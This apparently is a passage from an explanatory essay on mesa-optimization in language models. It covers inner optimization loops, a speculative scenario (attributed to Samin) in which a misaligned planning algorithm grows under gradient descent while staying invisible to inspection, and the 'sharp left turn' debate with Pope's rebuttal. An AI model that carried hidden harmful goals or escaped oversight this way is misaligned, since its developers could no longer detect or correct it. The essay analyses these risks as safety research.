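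If the result is instead worthless until the sixth repetition is complete, the layers behave like the six-part product, and the wait is about 2,500 units of time. The draft's argument therefore works for some loops, but not for those that gradually improve an answer, as many optimization algorithms do.

A comment on the draft adds that such loops may be easier to build than they look. An attention layer is already close to performing one step of gradient descent, so each layer wouldn't have to discover a complicated procedure from scratch. Another reader asks why this should refute the whole comparison, since genes could still have an advantage even if weights can build optimizers too. This objection seems right, because showing that weights can build optimizers doesn't show that they can do it as easily as genes can.

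The evolutionary half of the draft's argument is that one mutation can install a loop. This depends on how large a change one mutation can make and on the reuse of existing parts. The draft imagines the mutation adding a structure to a brain that can already respond to it, much as the *E. coli* duplication gave an existing transport gene a new switch. A single mutation can supply the last missing piece of a loop without building everything the loop uses.

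Language models also reuse their weights more than the draft's comparison suggests. They write one token at a time, using the same weights for each. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers of about four serial operations each, performs at most about 500 operations in a row per token. If such a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the chain can reach 500,000 operations. Each weight is then used a thousand times, which makes it more like a gene that acts throughout a lifetime.

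A reader of the draft asked whether long chains of reasoning count as loops. The writer agreed that models run in loops, but distinguished this from an explicit optimization algorithm inside a single pass through the network. The distinction matters for the narrow claim about hidden search, but less for whether a trained system can search, because a model can propose several plans in text, compare them and choose one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also lists the ability to store and reuse intermediate results among the factors that make mesa-optimizers more likely.

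### An algorithm growing beneath another

Samin drew a speculative warning from the modular addition results, in which a general algorithm grew while memorization still produced almost all the answers. If a misaligned algorithm (one with goals its developers don't want) could achieve a lower loss, gradient descent might build it gradually, even if developers had tried to shape training so that a simple, well-behaved algorithm ended up in control. People inspecting the network might mistake the early stages for noise. In Samin's example, a neuron appears to distinguish cats from dogs, but 2 percent of its activity is part of planning to kill someone.

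The argument depends on gradient descent strengthening parts whose benefits are still too small for people to see. This is mainly an assumption about step size, and it is fairly plausible. Sampling noise averages out over many examples, so training on ten trillion examples can respond to a steady effect about 3,000 times smaller than researchers could measure with a test on one million. Weight decay or changes elsewhere in the network could still prevent the effect from accumulating.

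However, the loss can drive an algorithm's growth this way only if the algorithm has at least a faint effect on the model's predictions. The algorithm's quality and the strength of its connection to the output multiply each other, as *a* and *b* did, so with no connection, improving it wouldn't change the loss.

That is the best reply to the claim that the algorithm would be invisible, but it is only partly reassuring. In modular addition, researchers found the trace by isolating frequencies they had already identified in the finished network. With an unfamiliar algorithm in a language model, they wouldn't know what to look for, and accuracy tests could easily miss it.

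Samin's scenario also combines a capability with a goal. Planning could help with many training tasks, which would explain why gradient descent strengthens it, but not why the planner would have harmful goals. Gradient descent pushes against a goal that makes the model perform worse in training, and neither strengthens nor removes one that has no effect on performance. A harmful goal therefore needs its own explanation, such as one of the routes that Carlsmith considers.

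### Whether general reasoning would arrive suddenly

If general reasoning needs several parts that are useless alone, the product equations seem to predict a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. *Risks from Learned Optimization* supplies much of the premise in its remark about reachability, but doesn't draw this conclusion about timing. Soares has separately predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to generalize widely while its good behavior does not. People often compare this prediction to the rapid rise of humans.

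How sudden the rise would be depends heavily on the number of parts. The times below are for equal parts that start at 0.1, with a target product of 1.

| Number of parts | Time until the product reaches 10 percent | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 1.5 |

If a training run lasted 100 days and ended when the product reached 90 percent, the rise would take 65 days with two parts, 20 days with three, and less than an hour and a half with six.

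This depends on the updates having a direction, because the early slopes are so weak. It doesn't depend on updating all the weights at once, since updating them in turn produced much the same curve in the *ab* example. But what makes the rise sudden also makes it unreliable. If the six parts start at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the wait increases from 2,500 to 40,000, so a run long enough for the first case would stop near the start of the plateau in the second. Noise and weight decay could stop the growth altogether. An ability with this many coupled parts might therefore appear very suddenly or, quite possibly, not appear at all.

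Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) challenges the comparison with humans. Pope points out that what animals learn during their lives disappears when their generation dies, leaving only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. A species that begins to pass on its knowledge can therefore improve very quickly without any sudden change in its brains. Gradient descent already keeps its updates from one step to the next, so it has no equivalent loss of learning to overcome.

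Pope's reply removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't address the mathematics of coupled parts. A better reply to the argument from coupled parts is that general reasoning probably doesn't need all its parts in place before any of them helps. Remembering relevant facts, following a rule and checking an answer each help a language model predict some of its text. Because training rewards these intermediate stages, general reasoning seems more likely to develop in steps than all at once. Even if some combinations appeared abruptly, they could appear at different times for different tasks, which would make the overall improvement look gradual.

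This reply is weaker for any particular component that has no earlier use. OLMo-2 1B still lacked the matching circuit after training on 4 trillion tokens, which shows that a model can improve on many predictions without acquiring every mechanism that would help it. This finding doesn't show that general reasoning depends on such a component.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a sudden change will happen during training. They suggest that the remaining gap between AI and human thinking might close slowly through steady improvements, through better ways of training models to reason at length, or overnight through a new architectural insight. In the last case, the jump would come from people changing the network's design and could happen even if gradient descent improved every part gradually.
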